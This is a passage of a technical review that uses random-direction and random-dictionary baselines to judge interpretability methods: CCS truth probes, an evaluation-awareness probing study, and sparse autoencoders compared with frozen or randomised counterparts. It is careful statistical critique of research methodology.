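The same thing can happen in 1,024 dimensions. The squared cosines between $\delta$ and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. Twenty such directions can therefore each have a cosine of 0.22 with $\delta$, about seven times the typical value for a random direction. Each keeps 5% of the squared distance between the means, which is enough if training finds directions with little noise. Burns likewise expected that many different boundaries could separate two well-separated clusters. He wanted to know whether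 the 20 probes classify questions differently, which can't be determined from their accuracies alone.

In a further experiment, Roger removed the direction joining the two class means from all activations. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels then fell to about 50%. Most data would behave this way, so the result does not show that he had found a unique direction for truth. Removing that direction makes the two class means coincide, and for Gaussian classes with equal covariance, no linear classifier can then beat chance. A commenter showed the same effect with artificial data. Roger agreed that the effect is not specific to neural networks, though it can fail when outliers distort the means.

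### Prominent directions that are not truth

If half the variance of the pair differences lies along the truth direction, then taking the first principal component, which is the direction of greatest variance, should find it too. Burns and colleagues tried this, and it averaged 70.1%, close to the 71.2% of CCS.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, looked at individual datasets. They trained CCS probes from 30 random starting points on activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and also classified with single principal components of the pair differences. These are their accuracies when they read the activations at the answer token:

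| Dataset | CCS (average) | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 99% | 99% | 63% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 47% |
| IMDB film reviews | 87% | 87% | 58% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 59% | 54% | 71% |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 54% | 49% | 68% |

On the first three datasets, the direction of greatest variance does as well as CCS. On COPA and RTE, the second component is much better than the first, and CCS mostly fails to find it. The most prominent contrast in COPA was whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. Random directions probably do much worse on datasets like these, as Burns suspected, because most of the variance has little to do with the label.

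However, CCS does more than search for the first component. When Schouten and Bloem instead read the activations at the final full stop, the first component scored 51% on the city dataset and the second scored 97%, while CCS still reached 99%.

They also trained probes with only one of the two losses. On five datasets where CCS worked well, the confidence loss alone gave 81% to 100% accuracy, and the consistency loss alone gave 60% to 70%. Most of the accuracy came from the confidence loss, which pushes probes towards directions with high variance. The consistency loss, which was supposed to single out truth, contributed less.

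Other features can occupy the prominent direction. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. They ran Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, on these prompts and trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points, using Roger's untrained probes as the floor for their comparisons. The methods that used no labels recovered the sentiment of the reviews well until the extra words were added. Accuracy on sentiment then fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. The paper also proves that for any yes-no property of the questions, some probe has zero CCS loss.

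The extra word can affect the pair differences even though it is the same in both texts of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that if a model represents combinations of features, the effect of changing "positive" to "negative" can depend on whether "Banana" or "Shed" follows. The pair differences then form two groups, and the gap between them can obscure the smaller variance due to sentiment. They removed this gap by sorting the pairs into clusters and centring each cluster separately. In Mistral-7B, another open model, this raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of the first principal component from 0.51 to 0.81.

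So a high score from untrained probes shows that the labels correlate with a prominent feature of the pair differences, but it is weak evidence that this feature is truth. Film reviews labelled by sentiment are especially ambiguous, because the "true" completion also matches the review's tone.

### Random directions for evaluation awareness

In the second case, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau studied whether activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt suggests an evaluation and the other a real user. At each layer, they averaged the differences in activations within the pairs to get one learned direction.

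They tested these directions on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and 100 from WildChat, a set of real conversations. In all six models, which had between 7 and 49 billion parameters, the AUROC at the best layer exceeded 0.7. As a control, they replaced the learned direction at each layer with a random unit vector. The AUROC, averaged over 10 seeds, stayed near 0.5 at every layer of every model. They concluded that the separation came from the learned direction and was not a general property of the activations.

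An average AUROC of 0.5 cannot support that conclusion, because random directions give this average on any data. The directions $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely to be drawn, and if one has an AUROC of 0.9, the other has 0.1. Even if every random direction separated the prompts perfectly, half would score 1 and half would score 0, so the average would still be 0.5.

Only the spread is informative. For signs left to chance, the single-direction formula gives the AUROC a standard deviation of

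$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho^2}{2+\rho^2}},$$

before sampling noise. The same geometry looks very different under the two scoring rules:

| Ratio $\rho$ | Average accuracy, sign chosen with labels | Average AUROC, sign left to chance | Standard deviation of that AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.34 |

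Only the last row fits Roger's 75%. If he had reported an average AUROC without the swap, his untrained probes would have looked useless.

Heidari and colleagues plot the spread as a band of one standard deviation and describe it as "tightly concentrated" around 0.5, but don't give a number. With 100 prompts of each kind, sampling noise alone produces a standard deviation of 0.04. If the band is about that wide, random directions carry almost no information about the source of a prompt, and the control supports the paper's conclusion.

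The exact spread of the random scores matters because the paper reports the best layer, so a fair random baseline would also use the best layer for each draw. In a model with 64 layers and a fresh direction at each, the best of 64 random scores would average about 0.60 if the standard deviation were 0.04. If it were 0.10, the best would average about 0.73, as high as some learned directions might score.

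The band is harder to interpret because the procedure numbers the random directions within each seed. It is therefore unclear whether the band shows the spread of individual directions or of averages over several. Averaging 25 independent directions would make the band five times narrower, regardless of the data.

The same study also uses a random baseline that avoids the symmetry problem. It correlates each prompt's probe score with a rating of how openly the model's response mentions being tested. For random directions, it reports the largest absolute correlation over all seeds, so positive and negative results can't cancel. In four of the six models, the learned direction's strongest correlation was below this baseline.

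Even a very narrow band would not show what the learned direction represents. The MASK and WildChat prompts also differ in topic, style and length, as the paper acknowledges, and a direction that tracked one of those differences would beat random directions just as easily. The design of the 16 training pairs is better evidence against this explanation, because the pairs hold topic and style fixed.

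### Why the two baselines differ

The difference in how signs were chosen could by itself explain the gap between 75% and 0.5. Roger used the test labels to choose the sign of each untrained probe, while the random directions in the evaluation study kept the signs they were drawn with.

If the band in the evaluation study is narrow, the activations must differ as well. CCS classifies the difference between two versions of the same text, whereas the evaluation probe scores each prompt separately, so everything that distinguishes one conversation from another stays in the activations as noise. Roger also kept only datasets that a labelled probe could solve, and his highest scores came from the easy ones.

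To compare the two cases directly, one would score each random direction in the evaluation study by the larger of its AUROC and 1 minus its AUROC, then average the scores. The average would be about 0.53 if there were only sampling noise, and about 0.80 if the prompts were as easy to separate as the pairs behind Roger's 75%.

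## Sparse autoencoders trained around random vectors

Roger used the labels only to choose each untrained probe's sign. Sparse probing uses them much more heavily, to search tens of thousands of latents for the few that best fit a concept. The search might therefore produce a good score regardless of what training did to the latents. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with some weights held at or near random values. According to their abstract, these baselines "match" ordinary SAEs. In their detailed results, the baselines do less well than this suggests, and the one that most resembles a random projection does worst.

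### What stays random

Ordinary SAE training adjusts both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors. The three baselines restrict this in different ways:

| Baseline | Encoder vectors | Decoder vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Trained | Random and fixed |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Trained | Trained, but with a cosine of at least 0.8 to their random start |
| Frozen encoder | Random and fixed | Trained |

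The encoder computes the latent values that a sparse probe reads. Both decoder baselines train the encoder. Freezing the decoder changes which encoder gives the best reconstruction, but the probe still works on learned features. A high probing score with a frozen decoder is therefore weak evidence about random features.

The frozen encoder is much closer to a random projection. On Gemma-2-2B, it takes the dot product of each activation with 73,728 fixed random vectors, then sets most of the results to zero, leaving about 160 nonzero per token in the main comparisons. The probe uses the labels to pick one or five latents. None of the three baselines is fully random, although Chanin included SAEs with fully randomised weights among the controls in an audit of SAEBench.

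The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 lets a vector turn by 37 degrees. If $r$ is its random starting direction and $t$ is a perpendicular direction that would be useful to learn, training can move the vector to

$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,t,$$

which has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with $t$. That is about thirty times the typical cosine between two random vectors in 2,304 dimensions.

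Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 starting vectors lying within the permitted 37 degrees of a given direction is below $10^{-315}$. They infer that the baseline must succeed through "vanishingly small adjustments" to random directions. The calculation shows that the decoder vectors can't line up exactly with an arbitrary feature. But 37 degrees is not a vanishingly small adjustment, and a cosine of 0.6 between a vector and a feature reflects substantial learning.

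They trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They mainly used two SAE designs. BatchTopK keeps only the largest latent values in each batch of tokens, and JumpReLU sets a latent to zero when its value is below a learned threshold. They drew some random vectors uniformly over all directions and others with the same covariance as the activations.

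### Probing with one latent and with five

These are the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each baseline uses the kind of random vectors chosen for it in the paper. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.852 | 0.720 |
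| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.570 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.475 | 0.641 |

No single baseline in this table matches the trained SAE on both probing and causal editing. The abstract compares baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for causal editing with the trained SAE's 0.72 on each, but the two baseline scores come from different SAEs. The SAE with the frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but does badly at causal editing. The one with the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on causal editing but trails the trained SAE by six points in one-latent probing.

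The gaps are wider with five latents. The trained SAE gains 13 points from the four extra latents, while the soft-frozen decoder gains only six. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix and suggest that the baselines are worse at combining complementary features. Of the three baselines, the soft-frozen decoder has the best reconstruction but the worst five-latent probing score, which supports their broader claim that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an SAE has isolated concepts.

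For the question of random features, the frozen encoder is the comparison that matters most. These are its probing scores in all six main settings, using uniformly drawn vectors:

| Model, layer and design | Trained, one latent | Frozen encoder, one latent | Trained, five latents | Frozen encoder, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12, BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.638 | 0.849 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 12, JumpReLU | 0.704 | 0.635 | 0.843 | 0.747 |
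| Gemma 19, BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.722 | 0.900 | 0.812 |
| Gemma 19, JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.701 | 0.900 | 0.795 |
| Llama 16, BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.874 | 0.798 |
| Llama 16, JumpReLU | 0.798 | 0.682 | 0.882 | 0.766 |

The frozen encoder scores 5 to 12 points below the trained SAEs with one latent and 8 to 12 points below with five. On average, its advantage over the chance score of 0.5 is 68% of the trained SAEs' advantage with one latent and 73% with five. A large part of a typical sparse probing score therefore doesn't depend on a learned encoder, but the gap is too large to call the two equal.

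Trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of the paper's 30 one-latent comparisons, which covered three layers, two designs and five versions of the baselines. One of the 21 was against a frozen decoder on Llama that failed to train and scored exactly 0.500, so a fairer count is 20 of 29. The other nine comparisons don't show that the baselines match trained SAEs. On Llama, the soft-frozen decoders scored 1.4 and 3.0 points lower, and neither difference was significant, but scores there varied between runs with standard deviations of 3 to 5 points, so the test could easily have missed a real gap of that size.

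### Interpretability and causal editing

To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE. For each latent, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read up to 15 passages that activated it most strongly and described what they had in common. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages activated the latent, when half of them did. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

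The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on this test, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Some of its latents had clear descriptions, such as names of sports teams, which is remarkable for random vectors, but most were hard to describe.

The causal editing test is called RAVEL. In one example, the researcher takes a sentence about Paris and replaces some of its latent values with those for Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The score averages the rate at which the intended attribute changes and the rate at which the other attributes stay the same.

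An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the intended change and 1 on leaving everything else alone, for an average of 0.5. Many of the apparent ties are close to this score, so they are weak evidence about what the SAEs learned. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the frozen encoders 0.49. On Llama, the trained SAEs scored 0.53, and the frozen-decoder SAE that failed to train scored 0.485 despite explaining none of the variance.

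Only layer 12 of Gemma gives a useful comparison. There, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above the do-nothing baseline, and the frozen encoder scored 0.14 above it. The SAE with a soft-frozen decoder did as well as the trained SAE, but its encoder was trained and its decoder vectors could rotate far from their initial directions.

Korznikov and colleagues have drawn two different conclusions from these experiments. In one version of the abstract, they suggest that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the version on the ICML website, they conclude that current evaluation metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The results support the second, narrower conclusion, but the first needs more evidence because a test that fails to separate two SAEs may be too weak. Their proposed protocol for future work is also more cautious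 than the word "match". Under it, researchers read the gap on each metric separately and do not treat the baselines as a single pass-or-fail test.

### Choosing the best of 73,728 random directions

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' probing scores to the size of the dictionary. They argue that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

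Let $t$ be the unit vector pointing from one class mean to the other, and let $u$ be a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions. Their cosine has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) gives the same figure for the typical cosine. For $d$ = 2,304, the standard deviation is 0.021 and the average absolute cosine is 0.017.

The chance that the cosine exceeds some value $c$ is at most $\exp(-dc^2/2)$. Among *m* random directions, the expected number above $c$ is therefore at most $m\exp(-dc^2/2)$. This bound falls to 1 when

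$$c = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}},$$

so the best of the *m* directions should have a cosine of about this size. For *m* = 73,728 and *d* = 2,304, the result is 0.099, nearly six times the typical value.

Take the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with unit noise and means 20 apart, now in 2,304 dimensions. A direction with cosine $c$ keeps a separation of $20c$, which gives a best accuracy of $\Phi(10c)$. A typical random direction reaches 57%. Searching for the best one changes this considerably:

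| Random directions searched | Cosine of the best one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.063 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.077 | 78% |
| 73,728 | 0.099 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.110 | 86% |

(The formula is slightly generous. For 73,728 directions, the average best cosine is nearer 0.090, which gives an accuracy of 82%.)

Most of the benefit comes from the first thousand directions, because the cosine grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of directions. Chance alignment is therefore a problem for small dictionaries too, and making a dictionary ten times larger adds little.

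Selection also makes *k* a misleading measure of how much information a probe receives. While *k* unselected directions keep a share *k*/*d* of the squared separation, the best of *m* directions keeps $2\ln m/d$. The best direction from 73,728 therefore keeps as much as about 22 unselected ones. The five best keep as much as about 80 and would reach 97% in this example, compared with 68% for five chosen without the labels. Real frozen encoders scored 0.638 and 0.731 on Gemma layer 12, well below the 97% in the example. The example is easier than real probing tasks and leaves out the step in which the SAE sets most latents to zero.

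Chance alignment has a ceiling, which is useful for judging trained SAEs. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) proves that, for a uniformly random target, the largest cosine with any *m* directions is very unlikely to be much above

$$\sqrt{1-m^{-2/(d-1)}},$$

however one arranges the *m* directions. Here the limit is 0.098. It applies to a trained dictionary as much as to a random one, provided the target is unrelated to it. If a trained latent's vector had a cosine of 0.3 with a concept's direction in 2,304 evenly used dimensions, a search through 73,728 candidates would not explain it.

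The ceiling is much higher when activations occupy fewer dimensions. If the dictionary vectors and the target all lie in the same 100-dimensional subspace, the ceiling for 73,728 vectors is 0.45, and a cosine of 0.3 would be unremarkable. We therefore need to know the effective rank of the activations to tell whether an alignment is better than chance.

The same arithmetic helps to explain how random decoder vectors can rebuild activations. For any given activation, the 160 closest of 73,728 uniformly random vectors have an average cosine of only about 0.066 with it, but the best weighted sum of all 160 reproduces about 43% of its squared length. This share is $s/(1+s)$, where $s$ is the sum of the squared cosines, corrected for overlap between the vectors, and is about 0.75 here. Frozen decoders with uniformly drawn vectors explained 43% of the variance with BatchTopK and 46% with JumpReLU,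 so picking nearby random vectors for each activation would be enough to reach roughly those scores. The fully trained SAEs explained 85%.

### Why held-out examples don't help

One might expect a direction that wins such a large search to do badly on new examples. Boutin and Coupkova (2021), in *Optimality and complexity of classification by random projection*, studied nearly this procedure. They project the data onto *n* random lines, set a threshold on each, and keep the line with the best accuracy on *N* training examples. On average, the largest gap between training error and true error, over all the lines and thresholds, is at most

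$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(8nN)}{N}}.$$

With 10,000 training examples, the bound is 4.8 percentage points for one random direction and 6.7 for the best of 73,728. For an unrestricted linear probe in 2,304 dimensions, the bound is above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Searching random directions causes little overfitting because the bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

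A random direction that wins the search will therefore usually keep most of its accuracy on held-out examples, because it is partly aligned with the concept even though nobody trained it to be. Held-out data can show that a latent's score generalises to new examples, but not that the latent is better than a random direction chosen the same way. Testing that requires comparing its score with the random floor for a search of the same size.

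### Do trained decoders stay near their random start?

Korznikov and colleagues introduced the soft-frozen decoder to test an idea they call lazy training, in which an SAE reconstructs activations well while its vectors barely move from their random starting points. After 5% of its training steps, a JumpReLU SAE they tracked explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder vectors still pointed close to their starting directions. After 10%, the cosine similarities between the decoder vectors and their starting vectors were concentrated near 0.8.

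These measurements cover only the first tenth of training. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu followed SAEs for much longer and found that the decoder keeps changing after reconstruction has levelled off. Liu trained SAEs from different random starts, matched each decoder vector in one SAE to the closest vector in another, and averaged the cosines. Even unrelated random dictionaries score above zero on this measure, because each vector is matched to the best of many candidates. Liu calculated this baseline from the statistics of random unit vectors, to within 0.03% of the measured values.

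For a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, eventually reaching 0.73, or 2.44 times the random floor. For one layer of Pythia-410M, an open language model, the similarity between SAEs with enough training reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the floor. Decoders that stayed near independent random starts could not agree this closely. Lazy training may describe an SAE fairly well early on, but an early plateau in the loss doesn't mean that the SAE has finished learning its features.

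### A test with known features

Even when SAEs agree, they may not have found the features a network uses. Korznikov and colleagues also tested this directly, using artificial activations built from known features. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All the recovered features were among the most common.

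The outcome depends heavily on the set-up. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other designs recovered almost none. The artificial features also fired independently of one another, which the paper lists as a limitation. Still, the test shows that an SAE can reconstruct well while recovering very few of the features, so its explained variance isn't enough to determine whether its latents are the right ones.

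### Evidence for the trained latents

Defenders of SAEs do not appear to have published a direct reply to these baselines. The closest thing to a defence is by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), who assume in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a model builds each representation from a few "atomic" features drawn from a very large set. They prove that, under this assumption, an SAE with too few latents for the whole set should recover the most common features, and that larger SAEs should keep those and add rarer ones. The bias towards common features in the synthetic test fits this prediction, although the theorem also requires the SAE to have an appropriate sparsity.

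Peng and colleagues tested the idea on two models that turn texts into vectors, training SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, whereas the overlap between principal components was mostly zero and never more than 15%.

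Random starting vectors could not produce this much recurrence. It might come from patterns in the text that any network would preserve, but *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features did not recur across training runs when the SAEs were trained on an untrained GPT-2. Recurrence is therefore better evidence of learning than a high interpretability score, though many SAEs could still learn the same features without the network using them.

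Trained encoders have also clearly beaten random ones on a task that compares patterns of active latents instead of picking out a few latents for each concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses these patterns to match items such as statements in formal mathematics, giving more weight to rare latents. Its control replaces the encoder with a random one that has the same number of latents (131,072) and the same sparsity. The criterion, set in advance, was that the trained SAE had to be significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. It was ahead on 16 of the 17 eventually tested and tied on the other.

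In formal mathematics, the trained SAE led by 0.10 to 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that gives 1 when the correct match comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. These gaps are much larger than most in sparse probing, probably because the method compares whole patterns of latents, so a random dictionary gains little from a few latents that happen to align with a concept.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) gives a more direct indication of how concentrated the information is. It compared SAE latents with a dictionary of 65,536 random directions, keeping the 24 largest values per token in both cases. It then fitted a lasso, a readout that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero, to predict the number of participants in a clinical trial. The lasso kept 107 SAE latents but 408 random directions. This is what one would expect if the trained latents concentrated the relevant information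 in fewer features, although the counts don't measure accuracy and depend on how strongly the lasso penalises extra features.

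## A plain random projection in place of a sparse autoencoder

Each SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' main comparisons kept at least one trained part. Two other studies from 2026 replaced the whole dictionary with random vectors. Chanin did this to audit SAEBench, the test suite by Karvonen and colleagues, and *SAE-Audit* did it while predicting clinical trial outcomes. The random dictionary predicted clearly worse than the SAE on SAEBench, but about as well on one of the clinical tasks.

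### A random encoder on SAEBench

Chanin started with a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE has 16,384 latents, of which about 125 fire on an average token. Chanin randomised its weights and then tuned one threshold, shared by all latents, until the random version fired as often as the original. The result is a random projection to 16,384 numbers, with those below the threshold set to zero. Chanin then used the labels to pick five latents and fit a readout on them, as is usual in sparse probing.

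A separate control kept the trained weights but shuffled the decoder vectors among the latents. Each latent still fired on the same tokens as before, but it now added some other latent's vector to the sum. These are the average scores over three runs:

| Metric | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
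| Interpretability, judged by a language model | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The sae-probes suite is a larger version of sparse probing with 113 tasks. It grew out of work by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

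The random SAE trails by 11 points on sparse probing and by 14 on sae-probes. The sparse probing gap is real, because scores vary so little when the same SAE is retested that a difference of about 0.016 between two single runs is reliable. Still, 0.744 is a high score for random vectors, and Chanin warns that a casual user of the benchmark might take it for the score of a weak but meaningful SAE.

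These scores can be compared with each other but not with those in other tables, because Chanin ran reduced versions of several tests. In fuller runs, the same trained SAE scored 0.871 on sparse probing and 0.806 on sae-probes. The difference on sae-probes is puzzling, because Chanin does not list that test as reduced.

The shared threshold may also put the random SAE at a disadvantage. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* built its random dictionary in the same way. On average, 123 random latents fired per token, close to the real SAE's 128, but the median was only 50, and 11% of the random latents never fired on the sample. Activations share some dominant directions, so with a single threshold some tokens activate very many random latents and others very few. Keeping a fixed number of latents per token avoids this problem and might raise the random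 score somewhat.

### Measuring from the random floor

On a balanced task, a coin toss scores 0.5. Counted from there, the trained SAE's 0.858 is 72% of the way to a perfect score, but five random latents already get 49% of the way. A floor-adjusted score starts from the random floor $f$ instead. If the learned features score $s$, it is

$$\frac{s-f}{1-f}.$$

With $s = 0.858$ and $f = 0.744$, this gives 45%. The random SAE gets 25.6% of the examples wrong and the trained one 14.2%, so the trained SAE makes that much fewer errors. On sae-probes the figure is 53%.

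Measuring from the random floor also corrects for the base rate. If 80% of the examples belong to one class, a readout on random features can benefit from that too, so $f$ will be about 0.8 or higher. However, the floor is valid only for the tasks, number of latents, dictionary size and kind of readout used to measure it. The adjusted score also becomes unstable when the floor is high. In Chanin's case, noise between runs moves the score by about two percentage points. With a floor of 0.95 and an SAE at 0.97, the same noise would move it by about 12 points.

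Without a floor, two dictionaries can look closer in performance than they are. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) built a dictionary of 16,000 concepts from the signs of the entries in Gemma-3-4B's output matrix. They did not train the dictionary, although the matrix comes from a trained model. On four sparse probing datasets, the dictionary scored 0.837 with one feature, against 0.891 for an SAE of similar size. They describe this as retaining 92% of the SAE's accuracy above chance.

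They did not include a random dictionary in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 92% is due to their method. If random features had scored 0.80, their dictionary would have kept 41% of the SAE's lead over random features. With 50 features, the two dictionaries tied at about 0.945. A random dictionary's score wouldn't change that tie, but with that many features it might have come close to 0.945 as well.

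Liu likewise measured the similarity between SAEs relative to a random floor. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited compute, this similarity could still be within 1.5% of the floor when reconstruction appeared to have converged.

### What the shuffled decoder shows

Shuffling the decoder didn't change either probing score, because a sparse probe uses only the encoder's output. It also didn't change the interpretability result, because that test measures only whether a description predicts when a latent fires.

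The shuffled SAE would still be useless for many things people want to do with latents. If a latent fires on French text but adds the vector for legal terminology, turning it up or down will not make the output more or less French. A high probing score is therefore no evidence that the decoder vectors point in meaningful directions.

The other three metrics do use the decoder, and shuffling it made the scores on all three much worse. In causal editing, both damaged SAEs scored 0.29, while an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, so their edits must have changed attributes that should have stayed the same.

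Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example where every doctor is male. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much better the probe then classifies professions on balanced data. Targeted probe perturbation trains a probe for each of several classes, removes the latents that matter most to one class, and measures how much more accuracy that class's probe loses than the others.

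Random SAEs score about zero on both tests, which is a good property for a metric but doesn't guarantee that it ranks trained SAEs correctly. Chanin recommends against using either test. On synthetic activations with known features, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation scores fell during training when the test removed 50 or more latents. With ten latents removed, the trained SAE scored 0.046, but by Chanin's rule for single runs, the noise on this SAE means two scores must differ by about 0.06 to be reliably distinct.

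### Predicting clinical trials with random features

*SAE-Audit* compares three sets of features from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. The first set is the 65,536 latents of a public SAE. The second is a random dictionary with the same number of random unit vectors. The third is the neurons, which are the entries of the activation itself with negative values set to zero.

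For each token, the method keeps the 24 largest SAE latents, the 24 largest random features or the two largest neurons. A feature counts as present in a trial's protocol if the method keeps it on at least one of the first 512 tokens. The readout's only input is whether each feature is present. On one task it predicts whether a trial will finish or stop early, and on the other it predicts how many participants the trial will enrol.

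| Features | Number used, completion | Balanced accuracy | Number used, enrolment | Average error (participants) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 162 | 64.8% | 107 | 363 |
| Neurons | 92 | 56.9% | 28 | 383 |
| Random dictionary | 162 | 62.9% | 107 | 379 |
| Random dictionary, all selected | – | – | 408 | 361 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%. On completion, the SAE scores 1.8 points higher than the random dictionary, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.9. Both used 162 features, so this result does not clearly show that the SAE concentrates the information in fewer features.

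Enrolment gives a different result. Always guessing the median enrolment of past trials gives an average error of 382 participants, so 107 random features are barely better than none. The SAE reduces the error by 19 participants with 107 features. The random dictionary matches the SAE when it uses 408 features. However, the 107 random features were those with the largest weights among the 408, and a search over sets of 107 might have found a better one.

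The readout also had far more random features than SAE latents to choose from. On the completion task, there were 38,115 random features but only 1,520 latents, because latents first had to pass a naming test. The random features therefore had many more chances to fit the labels well, so the near-tie on this task may understate how good the SAE's latents are. Keeping two neurons per token left only 96 neurons that were present in a useful share of protocols, which largely explains their poor accuracy.

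The completion task also shows why a perfect score can be the wrong ceiling. A probe on the full activations reached only 70.4%, even though it used more of each protocol. The SAE closes about 5% of the gap between the 62.9% floor and perfect accuracy, but about a quarter of the gap between that floor and the more realistic ceiling of 70.4%.

### Which features can be named

For every feature that a readout selected, a language model was given passages where the feature was active and passages where it was inactive, and wrote a short name for it. A second model was given only the name and had to sort 20 new passages into ten active and ten inactive ones. The name passed if the second model made no more than three mistakes. In the standard test, the active passages were those with the strongest activations. A harder test also included passages with weak activations.

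| Features | Completion, standard | Completion, harder | Enrolment, standard | Enrolment, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 46% | 25% | 38% | 16% |
| Neurons | 25% | 7% | 18% | 7% |
| Random dictionary | 20% | 4% | 16% | 7% |

The two dictionaries predict completion about equally well, but more than twice as many SAE latents as random features have names that work. The 408 random features in the enrolment model match the SAE's accuracy, and 14% of them pass the standard test.

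The pass rates in the table exaggerate how much easier a typical SAE latent is to name than a random feature, because the earlier naming test had already removed the SAE latents that were hard to name. Only 1,772 of the 11,082 latents that received a name in that test passed (16%), and the random features were not screened this way.

*SAE-Audit* includes another test that avoids the problem. It uses Chia, a collection of 1,000 trials in which experts marked 167 attributes in the eligibility criteria, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse. For each attribute, the test searches the entire dictionary for the feature that detects it best on half the trials, then computes that feature's F1 score on the other half. F1 is high only if the feature detects most of the trials with the attribute and gives few false alarms.

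SAE latents scored above 0.5 on 58 attributes, random features on 19 and neurons on 5. Above 0.7, the counts were 28, 4 and 0. The SAE and random dictionaries each have 65,536 entries, so the random dictionary's 19 attributes are a fair baseline for a search of that size. The neuron search had only 4,096 candidates. This is the best evidence in the study that individual SAE latents match human concepts more closely than random directions do. The test doesn't involve written names, but a feature that closely follows an expert's category should be easy to name.

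Chanin's audit supports the same conclusion. It sampled latents at random, without screening for names, and the trained SAE still scored higher on interpretability than the random one (0.790 versus 0.694).

### When there is no readout to fit

A fitted readout can approximate the target direction with a weighted sum of many random features, even if none of them means anything alone, but a method that relies on the meaning of each feature can't. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* matches items by their patterns of active latents and shows this difference by reporting results with and without extra weight for rare latents.

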